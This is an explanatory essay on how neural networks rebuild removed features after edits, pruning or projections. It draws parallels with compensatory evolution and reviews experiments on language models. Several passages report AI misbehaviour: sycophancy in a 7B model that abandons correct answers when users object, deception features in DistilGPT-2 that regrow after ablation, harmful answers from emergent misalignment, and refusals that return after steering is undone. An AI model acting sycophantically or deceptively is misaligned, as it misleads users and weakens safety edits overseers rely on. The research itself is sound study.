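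Other compensation holds up better across environments. In *Compensatory evolution to DNA replication stress is robust to nutrient availability*, Natalino and Fumasoni (2025) evolved 48 yeast populations without *CTF4*, a gene involved in copying DNA, at four glucose levels for 1,000 generations. The same four genes repeatedly acquired mutations at every level. A strain with three of these mutations did better than its ancestor whether glucose, nitrogen or phosphate was scarce or plentiful. However, they varied only nutrients, while the failures above mostly involved drugs or other stresses.

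### Selection and gradient descent

Of the ways organisms cope with a lost gene, compensatory evolution is the most like retraining a damaged network. In both, the damage stays in place while a search changes other parts, and the changes that last are mostly those that help the cell leave descendants or lower the network's loss. Neither process favours the original part over a substitute that performs equally well. Canalization and transcriptional adaptation, by contrast, rely on mechanisms that existed before the damage.

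The size of the deficit also matters in both cases. Yeast strains with worse defects were more likely to recover, and in the earlier example of two components that should add up to 10, a larger shortfall produced a larger gradient.

*Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (Kaznatcheev and Kording, 2022) compares training to the development of one body rather than to evolution. In a developing body, blood vessels grow in response to signals from tissues that need oxygen. Evolution, in the paper's comparison, happens among the algorithms that researchers publish, copy and modify. The comparison with development fits in that training changes a single network, as relearning to walk after losing a leg changes a single animal. But the paper's aim is to explain why deep learning succeeded as a field. For predicting what happens around a fixed deletion, the more relevant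 similarity is that training and evolution can both find a substitute that no existing repair mechanism specifies.

Gradient descent is a much more efficient search than evolution. The gradient gives the direction in which each weight should move, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they would help. In a network with a million weights, a small step in a random direction typically changes the loss by about a thousandth as much as an equal step along the gradient, and half of such steps increase it. Populations therefore often have to wait for a suitable mutation. In the tryptophan experiment, 21 of 24 populations with an unusually high mutation rate recovered, compared with 10 of 24 with a normal rate.

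Random mutations are also much more likely to break a protein than to improve it, which helps explain why yeast so often compensated by losing another gene. Gradient descent can strengthen a connection as easily as weaken it, and it usually changes many weights slightly instead of a few drastically. The specific ways yeast compensated are therefore a poor guide to how a network will do so.

Evolution also needs a population, whereas ordinary training updates a single set of weights. The equivalent of several yeast populations is several copies of the same edited network, each trained on the examples in a different random order. Since populations with the same deletion recovered in different ways, a single retrained network could easily misrepresent what training tends to do.

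Finally, a developer can replace a network's objective, whereas a cell always has to grow and divide to leave descendants. But an experimenter can change which functions a cell needs for growth. While tryptophan lasted, the *Salmonella* mutants grew as fast as normal bacteria, so regaining the ability to make it would have given a cell no advantage. Similarly, fine-tuning a network on data that never require a removed behaviour creates no training pressure to restore it.

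## How gradient descent rebuilds a removed feature

For a simple network, one can calculate how strongly training pushes a removed feature to return and where it will reappear. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay from a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, describes the problem informally. In its example, a model learns maths from text written in pirate-speak. A developer who wants only the maths might block the part of each update that lies along the pirate directions. The essay says this fails because producing pirate-speak still reduces the model's training loss, so the model learns another way to express it.

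Later in 2026 Fel and colleagues, also at Goodfire, derived a precise version for a related edit. Their projection acts on the activations instead of the updates and stays in place while the rest of the network trains. They worked mainly with a linear network, in which every layer only forms weighted sums of its inputs. Extra layers add nothing to what such a network can compute, but *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) explains that they dramatically change how it learns, because the output depends on products of weights from different layers. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013) found that these networks improve rapidly after long plateaus, much as nonlinear ones do, and derived exact formulas for the process.

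### A network with one feature removed

Suppose a network has two inputs, a feature *k* that the developer is happy to keep and a feature *x* that the edit will remove. If the network scored résumés, for instance, *k* might be the applicant's experience and *x* the applicant's gender. An encoder *W* turns the inputs into a hidden vector *z*, and a head *w* turns *z* into the output:

*z* = *W*ₖ*k* + *W*ₓ*x*

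output = *w*·*z*

The encoder's two columns, *W*ₖ and *W*ₓ, are the directions along which it writes each feature. Fel and colleagues first train the network until it predicts as well as it can. Then they insert a projection *P* between the encoder and the head, so the output becomes *w*·*Pz*. The projection deletes the direction that carries *x* and leaves the rest of *z* unchanged. They then continue training on the same task.

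This works only if *x* has its own hidden direction, which is not always the case. A two-layer linear network with one output, trained from very small weights, learns to map all its inputs onto a single hidden direction, so deleting one feature would delete the others too. Fel and colleagues therefore start from an encoder that already maps its inputs onto perpendicular directions, as a stand-in for a network shaped by pretraining.

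Suppose the correct output is *k* + 2*x*, where the features *k* and *x* vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1. Hidden unit 1 holds *k*, hidden unit 2 holds *x*, and the head's weights on them are 1 and 2. The projection sets unit 2 to zero, which changes the output from *k* + 2*x* to *k*.

### Why the old encoding stays frozen

Gradient descent changes each weight according to its effect on the loss. Raising the encoder weight that carries *x* into hidden unit *i* by a small amount *ε* raises the unit's value by *εx*. This changes the output by *εx* times (*Pw*)ᵢ, where *Pw* is the head with its component along the deleted direction removed. Projecting the head has the same effect on the output as projecting the hidden vector. The loss then changes by the change in output times *δ*, the slope of the loss with respect to the output. If the loss is half the squared error, *δ* is the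 output minus the correct answer.

The gradient is the average of this effect over the training examples, written E. Gradient descent moves the weights the opposite way, so

rate of change of *W*ₓ = −(*Pw*) E(*δx*)

The column for *k* follows the same rule, with *k* in place of *x*. For the head, the same reasoning gives

rate of change of *w* = −*P*(*W*ₖ E(*δk*) + *W*ₓ E(*δx*))

The projection removes any component along the deleted direction from both rates. The encoder therefore keeps writing *x* along that direction, and the head keeps its old weights for reading it. These weights receive no gradient because changing them cannot affect the output. In terms of the earlier sum of *a* and *b*, the network can compensate for the edit but cannot reverse it.

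Someone inspecting the edited direction would therefore find it unchanged even after the network had fully recovered. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in language models. Refusals returned even though fine-tuning had restored almost none of the edited weights.

### What sets off the rebuild

The old encoding is frozen, but *W*ₓ can still grow in every other direction. Whether it grows depends on the two factors in its rate of change.

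The first, *Pw*, is the route to the output that survives the edit. The head reads *k* through this route, so a projection that leaves *k* alone must also leave the route open. The second, E(*δx*), measures whether the error varies with the removed feature. It is zero in a well-trained network, because otherwise relying on *x* a little more or less would lower the loss. The projection makes it nonzero. In the example, the error becomes *k* − (*k* + 2*x*) = −2*x*, so E(*δx*) is −2.

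The encoder column for *x* starts at (0, 1), meaning none in unit 1 and all in unit 2. *Pw* is (1, 0), so the column's rate of change is −(1, 0) × −2 = (2, 0). With a step size of 0.1, the first update takes the column to (0.2, 1). Unit 1 now holds *k* + 0.2*x*, and so does the output. The head does not move in this first update, because E(*δk*) is zero and *x* does not yet reach the head at all. From the second update on, both layers change:

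| Updates | Unit 1 holds | Head weight on unit 1 | Unit 2 holds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *k* | 1 | *x* | *k* |
| 1 | *k* + 0.20*x* | 1 | *x* | *k* + 0.20*x* |
| 2 | *k* + 0.38*x* | 1.04 | *x* | 1.04*k* + 0.39*x* |
| 5 | 0.97*k* + 0.84*x* | 1.23 | *x* | 1.19*k* + 1.03*x* |
| 10 | 0.83*k* + 1.24*x* | 1.43 | *x* | 1.18*k* + 1.77*x* |

After five updates the network has regained half of its original reliance on *x*, and after ten, almost 90%. The output gives *k* too much weight because the head reads both features through the same unit, but further training corrects this. Unit 2 and the head's weight of 2 on it never change.

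Removing the projection after ten updates would add the old route's 2*x* to the new route's 1.77*x*, so the network would rely on the feature almost twice as much as it should. Similarly, the yeast that had evolved without *BEM1* grew slightly worse with the gene than without it.

In general, the first update restores

step size × ‖*Pw*‖² × *β*

of the network's reliance on *x*, where *β* is the original reliance and ‖*Pw*‖ is the length of the surviving part of the head. That gives 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2 here. If the correct output were 2*k* + 2*x*, the head would read unit 1 twice as strongly and the first update would restore four times as much. Feature *x* therefore returns faster when the network makes heavier use of the features it is allowed to keep.

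The strength of the new encoding does not appear in either factor, so the encoding grows at full speed even when it starts from zero. For the same reason, a cleaner projection makes little difference. When Fel and colleagues tilted the deleted direction so that some of *x* leaked through, the rebuild started from a higher point but went at nearly the same speed.

If the task involves only *x*, the head uses unit 1 for nothing else, so *Pw* is zero and a perfect projection leaves the network with no gradient. Suppose instead that 0.01 remains in both the encoder and the head. The network's reliance on *x* through unit 1 is then only 0.0001, and each layer can grow only in proportion to the other. The reliance would take more than 20 updates to reach 0.2, compared with one update in the first example. Regrowth is likely to be blocked or slowed in this way for few features of a language model,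 because the output depends on a great many features at once.

This rebuild depends only on the current error and weights, whereas transcriptional adaptation depends on the form of the damage. Gradient descent would push a network that had never learned *x* to learn it in the same way, provided its head and its errors were the same.

### When nothing pushes the feature back

If E(*δx*) is zero, adding slightly more of *x* to the hidden vector would not change the loss to first order, so gradient descent has no first-order pressure to rebuild the feature.

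Suppose the developer inserts the projection and then fine-tunes the network on a new task whose correct output is *k*. The edited network already outputs *k*, so no weight changes. If the correct output is 3*k* instead, the error is −2*k* and the weights do change. But *k* and *x* are independent, so E(*δx*) is still zero, and the network strengthens its use of *k* without rebuilding *x*.

This result depends on *k* and *x* being independent. If they have a correlation of 0.5 in the new data, E(*δx*) is −2 × 0.5 = −1, and *x* starts to regrow even though the correct answer does not depend on it. It regrows because it roughly substitutes for the extra *k* that the network has not yet learned to use. The regrowth disappears if training continues long enough, but a run that stops early could leave some of it in place. To know whether a fine-tuning set would make a removed feature regrow, a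 developer would therefore have to check whether the feature correlates with the model's errors on that data, not just whether any examples display it.

E(*δx*) also measures only the linear relationship between the error and *x*. If the error depended on the square of *x*, and *x* were distributed symmetrically around zero, E(*δx*) would be zero. A linear network could not use this relationship, but a nonlinear one might.

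The equation also applies to other losses, with a different *δ*. For a yes-or-no prediction, the usual choice is the logistic loss, where *δ* is the predicted probability minus the correct answer of 0 or 1. Just after an exact projection, with normally distributed inputs, E(*δx*) is at most a quarter of its value under the squared error. The rebuild still starts immediately, but more slowly.

### A correlated feature returns in two phases

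In the main example, the network could recover only by bringing back *x*, because *k* carried no information about *x*. Often, though, a permitted feature partly predicts the removed one, and the network can recover some of the lost accuracy by relying more on the permitted feature. In a résumé model, for example, gaps in employment might partly predict gender.

Fel and colleagues solved this case for a squared-error loss, with some simplifications. They write *ρ* for the correlation between the two features, and assume that the network's reliance on each responds to the error at the same fixed rate. If that rate is 1, then at time *t*

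share of reliance on *x* restored = 1 − ½(e^(−(1+*ρ*)*t*) + e^(−(1−*ρ*)*t*))

extra reliance on *k* = ½(e^(−(1−*ρ*)*t*) − e^(−(1+*ρ*)*t*))

where the second line is a fraction of the original reliance on *x*. Time here is the number of updates multiplied by the step size, so with a step size of 0.01, *t* = 1 means 100 updates.

For a correlation of 0.9, the two exponents are −1.9*t* and −0.1*t*, so one part of the recovery is 19 times as fast as the other. When the features nearly always rise and fall together, the output depends mostly on the sum of their coefficients. The network corrects that sum quickly by relying more on both features. The split between them hardly affects the loss, so the network shifts reliance back from *k* to *x* slowly.

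| Time | Reliance on *x* restored | Extra reliance on *k* | Excess loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 19% |
| 1.64 | 55% | 40% | 4% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% | 0.7% |
| 30 | 98% | 2% | 0.01% |

Excess loss means the loss above the best achievable value, as a share of its value just after the edit. Fel and colleagues place the stopping time at the moment when the extra reliance on *k* peaks:

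*t* = ln((1 + *ρ*)/(1 − *ρ*)) / 2*ρ*

For *ρ* = 0.9, this time is ln(19)/1.8, or about 1.64. At that time e^(−1.9*t*) is 0.045 and e^(−0.1*t*) is 0.849, so the network has regained 1 − ½(0.894) = 55% of its reliance on *x*. The remaining excess loss is (1 − *ρ*²) times the square of the missing reliance, or 0.19 × 0.447² = 0.038. Nearly half of the edit's effect therefore remains, while the network has recovered all but about 4% of the performance it lost to the edit.

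This requires a high correlation between the features. If they were independent, a network that had regained 55% of its reliance on *x* would still have 20% of its excess loss. At a correlation of 0.5, the network has regained 62% of its reliance by the stopping time and still has 11% of its excess loss. With independent features, it would have 15% at the same level of reliance, so stopping early gains little at this correlation.

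Assuming equal rates overstates how much of the network's reliance on *x* returns. The encoder already writes *k* where the head can read it, so a change in either layer can increase the reliance on *k*. Just after the projection, only a change in the encoder can do this for *x*. In Fel and colleagues' setup, the rate for *k* therefore starts 1 higher than the rate for *x*. If the rates stayed at 2 for *k* and 1 for *x*, the fast phase would restore only about a third of the reliance on *x* instead of about half.

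Early stopping only delays the return of the feature. A network that trains to convergence ends up with its original reliance on *x*, however strong the correlation, so the method suits a short fine-tuning run much better than pretraining. Developers also would not know the correlation or the rates in a real model. They would have to estimate the stopping time, perhaps by watching for when the loss stops falling steeply and begins to fall slowly. With the logistic loss there is no exact formula, but Fel and colleagues saw the same two phases in simulations.

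### Every earlier block receives the signal

Fel and colleagues extended the calculation to networks with a residual stream, such as transformers, and placed the projection at one point in the stream. They allow the layers, which they call blocks, to be nonlinear.

A change in one block's output reaches the projection directly, whatever the blocks in between do with it, because the stream carries it forward. The error signal travels back along the same path. Every block before the projection therefore receives a signal to change the part of the stream that the projection lets through, in the directions that later layers already read. If a block ends in a linear map, as attention and MLP layers do, and *g* stands for the values entering that map, the direct path adds the term

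−(*Pw*) E(*δg*)

to the map's rate of change. This is the earlier formula with *g* in place of the input, and with *w* as a linear approximation of everything above the projection. If a block's internal values carry any information about *x* that correlates with the error, training pushes the block to write *x* into the surviving directions. Ten blocks that carried the feature equally strongly would together rebuild it about ten times as fast as one of them, at the same step size.

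Freezing gives much less protection here than in the two-layer network. Only the final linear map of the last block before the projection keeps its old component along the deleted direction. Earlier blocks can still change what they write there, because a later block may read it before the projection and copy it elsewhere. Blocks above the projection can also write to the deleted direction again, since the projection clears it at only one point. To keep the direction empty, a developer would have to repeat the projection after every later block. Attention can also bring in the feature from a different token's stream.

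### The toy residual network

To test the theory, Fel and colleagues trained a small residual network from five random starting points. Each input had six permitted features and one to be removed, all independent and normally distributed. The correct answer was yes or no, and the probability of yes depended on a weighted sum of the seven features. The weight on the removed feature was 2, and the others were random draws with a typical size of about 1. Because the answers were partly random, the best possible accuracy was 79.2% with all seven features and 60.8% without the removed one.

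The network had a stream of 32 numbers, with one MLP block below the projection and one above it. It trained for 10,000 steps before the edit and 6,000 after.

The result depended on which direction Fel and colleagues deleted. After they deleted the direction in which the stream moves, on average, when the feature changes, no linear probe (a weighted sum of the activations, fitted to detect a feature) could read the feature. When they instead deleted the direction that such a probe uses, accuracy stayed at 0.79 and a new probe could still read the feature perfectly.

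The direction that best detects a feature can differ from the direction along which the network writes it. Suppose one activation is *x* + *k* and another is *k*, where *x* is the feature. A probe detects *x* best by subtracting the second activation from the first, which uses the direction (1, −1). But the network writes *x* only into the first activation, along (1, 0). Deleting (1, −1) replaces both activations with their average, *k* + ½*x*, which still contains the feature. An edit along the probe's direction could therefore seem to survive retraining or to provoke instant compensation, even though it removed almost nothing that the network used.

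With the correct direction deleted and the projection held fixed, the network relearned the feature within 100 steps, 1% of the number it had originally trained for. By then, a linear probe on the projected stream explained 100% of the feature's variance. The network also returned to the best possible accuracy, 0.792, with the projection still operating.

This design also makes a control that applies random damage less necessary. No network can exceed 60.8% without using the removed feature, so general recovery from a disturbance cannot explain a return to 79.2%. It would still be useful to compare how quickly the network rebuilds the feature with how quickly it recovers from other damage.

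The theory also predicts that the feature should reappear in a direction it shares with the permitted features, as *k* and *x* share unit 1 in the example, because training writes it along the direction that the head already reads. Fel and colleagues checked this by deleting the feature's new direction at various points during retraining and measuring accuracy immediately afterward. In the first 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to between 0.42 and 0.56, below the 0.608 available without the feature, so the second deletion must have removed some of the permitted information too. The feature and the permitted information slowly separated with further training, and over the last 2,000 steps accuracy after deletion was 0.57 to 0.60.

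Because of this overlap, a second edit soon after the network rebuilds the feature can reduce performance much more than the first edit did. Repeatedly erasing the feature during training also did not reliably stop the network from using it.

### Evidence from larger models

Fel and colleagues looked for the same pattern in larger networks, but most tests used penalties, which discourage a model from relying on a direction but don't delete it. In one, they trained image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds on photographs where the background always matched the type of bird. They penalised reliance on the direction that represented the background, and kept that direction fixed. As the theory predicts, the background's representation moved away from the penalised direction during training.

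That is evidence that the representation moved, but it doesn't show that the unwanted behaviour came back, because a model doesn't necessarily use a feature that a probe can read. Accuracy on the hardest images, where bird and background did not match, rose over the same period, so the classifier was relying on the background less than it had without the penalty.

Some results did not fit the predicted pattern. With one type of penalty, the image model DINOv2 lost much of its information about the background instead of moving it. The accuracy of newly fitted probes fell from 0.98 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. In a 7-billion-parameter language model trained with a penalty on sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), a new component of the sycophancy direction did appear, but it stayed smaller than the original and hardly overlapped with what the model was otherwise learning from the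 data. The prediction that a rebuilt feature will move therefore seems more general than the prediction that it will share a direction with permitted features.

A projection can also remain effective throughout a training run. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, kept one in place while fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on bad advice. Nadaf found no harmful answers to unrelated questions afterwards, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the data.

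### Where the derivation may fail

In the two-layer network, the frozen direction and the formula for the rate of regrowth follow from the chain rule, whatever the data. The predictions about speed also assume, among other things, that the network was well trained before the edit and that the projection removes the feature cleanly. The residual version treats everything above the projection as linear, which is reasonable just after the edit but becomes less so as the weights change.

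The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. Most language models train with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the update to each weight separately. Suppose the deleted direction is (1, 1) and the gradient is (1, −1), which has no component along it. If the optimiser doubles the first number, the update becomes (2, −1), which moves the weights along the deleted direction. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, would also change the weights that are frozen in the derivation. Both effects are closer to drift than to reversal, because neither works towards restoring the old encoding in particular.

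The larger uncertainty is whether these results apply to large models. The toy network has seven inputs, one of which is the most important for the task or close to it, and it trains on the same task after the edit. A dangerous capability in a language model may depend on many features in many layers, and ordinary fine-tuning data might reward it weakly or not at all. Backup components that already produce part of the behaviour would also reduce the error that drives the rebuild. The equations show what to measure in such a model, namely whether a route to the output survives and whether the errors still correlate with the removed feature. However, the toy network's recovery within 100 steps does not indicate how long a large model would take.

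## What happens when damaged networks are retrained

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (January 2024), Lo, Cohen and Barez ran an early direct test of whether language models relearn what an edit removed. They trained three small models to find the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in text. They then removed the neurons most associated with place names and retrained the models on the same task.

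Engineers have long pruned networks, removing parts and retraining the rest, mostly to make them smaller. Lo and colleagues trace the practice to 1989 work by Yann LeCun and colleagues. In 2019 Deepak Mittal and colleagues found that image networks recover after losing randomly chosen filters, and in 2022 Shiwei Liu and colleagues trained randomly pruned networks from scratch and matched the accuracy of full ones. These results suggest that networks have spare capacity, but the damage was random, so the results don't show what happens after a targeted loss.

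### Removing place names

Lo and colleagues compared each neuron's average activation on place names with its average on other words, and ranked the neurons by the size of the difference. They set the weights of the top half to zero, then retrained the network for up to eight epochs (passes through the training data).

The models were scored with F1, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of the names a model marks that are correct and recall *R* is the share of the real names it finds. The pruned DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, had a precision of 0.019 and a recall of 0.147, so its F1 was 0.034.

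| Model and pruning | Before | Just after pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

These scores cover all entity types. For place names alone, the score in one DistilBERT run fell from 0.959 to 0.049, then recovered to 0.941 after two epochs of retraining.

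The concept came back partly in earlier layers. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer held 22% of the neurons that responded most distinctively to place names, after adjusting for the number of working neurons in each layer. After retraining it held 9%, while layer 4's share had risen from 14% to 20%. Pruning explains some of this shift, because it left the late layers with the neurons least related to place names. When Lo and colleagues repeated the experiment with people's names, the last two layers still responded most distinctively after retraining, so the concept had spread towards the middle of the network while remaining in the last layers.

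The DistilGPT2 figures are a poor basis for any claim about relocation. The last layer of the unpruned model holds 26% of the distinctive neurons in the targeted experiment but only 7% in the random one, although both experiments started from the same kind of model.

### Were the new neurons already primed?

Lo and colleagues suggest that the neurons that took over were "primed" because they already represented something similar. One DistilBERT neuron originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After eight epochs, it responded most to "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". It had gained an association with places and kept some of its old ones, rather like the *Salmonella* enzymes that probably took on a second reaction.

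There is a theoretical reason to expect priming. In the residual-network version of the rebuild, training pushes a block more strongly to write the missing feature if the block's internal values already correlate with the error. A neuron that responds weakly to nationalities would therefore have a head start in rebuilding a nationality feature over one that responds only to punctuation.

The evidence that neurons relearn concepts similar to those they already represented is weaker. For each neuron, Lo and colleagues scored the similarity in meaning between the five words that activated it most before pruning and the five that did so after retraining. In DistilBERT, neurons that had strongly relearned place names tended to score high. But a neuron that hardly changes also scores high, and in DistilGPT2 most neurons did so whether or not they had taken up place names. For people's names, the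 layer averages even run counter to the claim. The last two layers, which represented those names most distinctively after retraining, had similarity scores of only 0.11 and 0.04, compared with 0.93 for the first. Lo and colleagues caution against drawing a definite link. A better test would be whether a neuron's response to place names before pruning predicts how much of the concept it takes on.

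### How much the experiment establishes

Removing half of a model's neurons is a very broad edit. About 30% of the entities in the data are places. If DistilBERT had lost only those, its recall would have dropped to about 0.66 and its F1 to about 0.77. Its F1 actually dropped to 0.034, so the pruning destroyed nearly all of the model's ability to recognise names of any kind.

The random control also doesn't settle whether the targeting mattered. In DistilGPT2, random pruning cut F1 by about half, while targeted pruning cut it by only 11%. Lo and colleagues take the slower return to baseline after random pruning as a sign that the fast recovery is specific to concept neurons, but the randomly pruned model had much more performance to regain. It gained 0.111 F1 in the first two epochs, compared with 0.069 for the model with targeted pruning. In addition, the control they report is for DistilGPT2,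 but the dramatic collapse was in DistilBERT.

The retraining data labelled every place name, so training demand was about as high as it could be. DistilGPT2 ended well above its original score, so part of its gain must be ordinary learning that an undamaged model might also have achieved. The original models needed only three epochs of fine-tuning to learn the task, so recovery within two is fast, but perhaps not much faster than learning it the first time.

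It is also unclear whether the edit stayed in place. Lo and colleagues describe setting the weights to zero once, before retraining, and do not mention holding them there. Whether this matters depends on which weights they zeroed. Suppose a neuron contributes *v* × *f*(*u* × input) to the output, where *f*(0) = 0. The gradient on *v* is proportional to *f*(*u* × input), and the gradient on *u* is proportional to *v*. If both weights are zero, both gradients are zero and the neuron stays inactive. If only *v* is zero, the neuron still computes its old feature, and the first update can start to reconnect it. A plot of DistilBERT after eight epochs marks the pruned neurons as inactive, so most of the recovery was probably compensation, though some may have come from reversal of the edit.

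Networks can reverse damage when nothing prevents it. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes models whose circuits were corrupted by fine-tuning on altered data. On a number-comparison task, three epochs of retraining on the original data brought an attention head back into the circuit it had dropped out of and restored a late MLP layer to its former role.

### Damage that cannot reverse

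Other experiments are designed so that retraining cannot reverse the edit. In the simplest, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer to match images with labels (*What needs to go right for an induction head?*). Each sequence contained two labelled images followed by a third from the same class as one of them. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the network had to find the matching image and copy its label, as induction heads do when they continue a repeated pattern.

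All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. Deleting the strongest one from the trained network reduced accuracy by only about 1%, to roughly 98%, which is about what that head could achieve alone. The seven weaker heads together could therefore replace it without retraining. Singh and colleagues did not use dropout, so this is another case of redundancy that arose without it.

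They then trained new networks from scratch with seven of the eight heads switched off throughout. Whichever head remained, the network still learned the task almost perfectly, though more slowly. Because these networks had never had the use of the other seven heads, the experiment tested first-time learning rather than recovery.

Two studies from 2026 permanently removed parts of much larger models. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) used versions of the model Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics or code. They removed neurons from the MLP layers, starting with those least specific to the model's speciality. They then fine-tuned the model on that speciality for two epochs using LoRA, which keeps the existing weights fixed and trains small additions to them.

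In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed whole layers, then trained all the remaining weights on school mathematics problems with solutions written by the intact model. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Model and task | Removed | Intact | After removal | After retraining | Share of loss regained |
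|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 35% of MLP neurons | 85.4 | 43.3 | 68.3 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, maths | 35% of MLP neurons | 94.5 | 57.9 | 73.8 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, code | 35% of MLP neurons | 62.8 | 6.7 | 31.1 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, maths | 35% of MLP neurons | 84.0 | 22.4 | 51.3 | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | Whole layers | 79.3 | 0.9 | 51.5 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, maths | Whole layers | 89.4 | 2.1 | 65.2 | 72% |

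A third model in the layer experiment, Mistral 7B, reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% when intact. So even when the training data directly required the lost skill, these models regained much of it but not all. More training might have helped, and Shrestha and colleagues do not claim that full recovery is impossible. They also tested a published model that had lost half its layers and then been trained on about 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning, it still reached only about half the original score on the same kind of problem.

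How well a damaged network recovers seems to depend on the task. After more general fine-tuning, the pruned Llama retained about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that required a written answer. Removing a single middle layer could also make Llama worse at sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, where the answer is one token. One possible reason is that a model with fewer layers can carry out fewer steps in sequence, and adjusting the remaining weights can't fully make up for that. Labelling names in a sentence may need fewer such steps, which would help explain why DistilBERT recovered so well after losing half its neurons.

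Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, used a different method to keep damage in place, in order to imitate aphasia, the loss of language after a brain injury. They used OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as DistilBERT. Each of its layers has 64 small networks called experts and sends each token to eight of them. They found the experts that mattered most for grammar or for meaning, replaced their weights with random numbers and froze them. They then trained only the undamaged experts, on everyday dialogue or on exercises for the impaired skill. The model partly recovered, and because the damaged experts could not change, this recovery was compensation by the undamaged ones.

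### Teaching the removed behaviour again

A safety edit would usually target something more specific than mathematics or grammar. In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) tried to remove deception from DistilGPT-2, the small model that Lo and colleagues had pruned. Kapelko used sparse autoencoders to find internal features that were more active on false statements than on true ones, and deleted up to 50 of them at a time. Kapelko then trained the model for five epochs on only false statements, and repeated this cycle of deletion and training ten times. The deception score dropped after each deletion and recovered during each round of training, often to a higher level than before.

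Training on false statements would teach almost any model to produce them, even one that had never done so. The score also measures how active certain features are, not how often the model says something false. Kapelko did not delete random features for comparison, a limitation noted in the paper.

Over the ten cycles, the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 41.5 to 56.5. (Perplexity is the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model equally uncertain, so higher is worse.) Kapelko attributes the increase to the model rebuilding deception from less suitable parts. But perplexity rose mainly during the training phases, and training for 50 epochs on a thousand false statements might have damaged the model's general ability even without any deletions.

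### When the concept moves but the behaviour stays away

In all the retraining experiments so far, the lost skill helped the network fit the training data. Fel and colleagues' experiments with penalties are useful because the network could fit the data without the unwanted behaviour. But penalties don't delete anything, so the results are only indirect evidence about fixed edits.

Fel and colleagues scored their bird classifier by its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, two of which it had never seen in training. Ordinary training of DINOv2 reached 51.6%. Penalties on the background direction raised this to between 93% and 97.7% when they recalculated the direction every 100 steps.

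The recalculation was necessary because the network kept encoding the background in other directions. Its reliance on the current background direction fell sharply after each penalty update but could grow again if the next update came too late. In one comparison, updating every 50 steps kept up with the regrowth and raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

Once the network had learned to recognise the birds, training put little pressure on it to use the background again, because either feature predicted the training labels perfectly. In the formula for two correlated features, a correlation of 1 stops the slow phase completely, so nothing shifts the network's reliance from the permitted feature back to the removed one. Regrowth did occur, but it depended on loss that the network could also eliminate in another way.

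Their sycophancy experiment followed the same pattern in a language model. After a stage of training on pairs of better and worse responses, OLMo 3 7B, an open model, becomes more likely to abandon an answer when a user objects to it. A language model judged less than 1% of these responses sycophantic, and filtering the data hardly helped. A penalty on the sycophancy direction kept the rate of abandoned answers close to its level before this stage, and the model retained most of the benefits of the training. This worked whether or not the researchers updated the direction, and a similar penalty worked in models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

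In the 7B model, the original direction became slightly worse at detecting sycophancy. Its chance of ranking a sycophantic example above an ordinary one fell from 98.1% to 93.1%, while a newly fitted detector still ranked them perfectly. The concept had therefore shifted slightly but was still fully readable, and the model did not act on it more. The model also fitted the training pairs almost as well as it would have without the penalty, so bringing sycophancy back would have lowered the loss very little.

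Fel and colleagues also tested erasure in a middle layer of DINOv2 while the whole network trained. They used LEACE, which makes the average activation the same with and without a concept. A new linear probe could then barely detect the background, but a nonlinear probe still ranked examples correctly more than 98% of the time, and linear probes worked again two layers later.

For example, two activations can encode whether a background is water or land in a way that no weighted sum can detect. They have the same sign for water, (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and opposite signs for land, (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both backgrounds average to (0, 0), but the product of the activations is 1 for water and −1 for land. Fel and colleagues show that layers of a common type carry some information in this form before any edit, and that training strengthens it if the developer keeps updating the erasure. The surviving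 information is therefore partly redundancy and partly compensation, and a developer who checked only with linear probes would miss both.

### Narrow edits in larger models

Researchers can now remove a capability from a large model with much less damage than Lo and colleagues did. In *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that were important for code but not for general text in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Setting 0.5% of the weights to zero cut the models' scores on a programming test from 62.8%, 48.8% and 38.4% to 0%. As a control, they zeroed the same number of other weights with similar sizes and positions, and the scores fell only to 59.8%, 47.0% and 32.3%.

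This control resembles the targeted edit much more closely than the random neurons did in DistilGPT2. The edit is still not very selective. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it also cut the school mathematics score from 81.5% to 18.0%, while the control cut it to 74.5%, and 0.5% of a model that size is tens of millions of weights.

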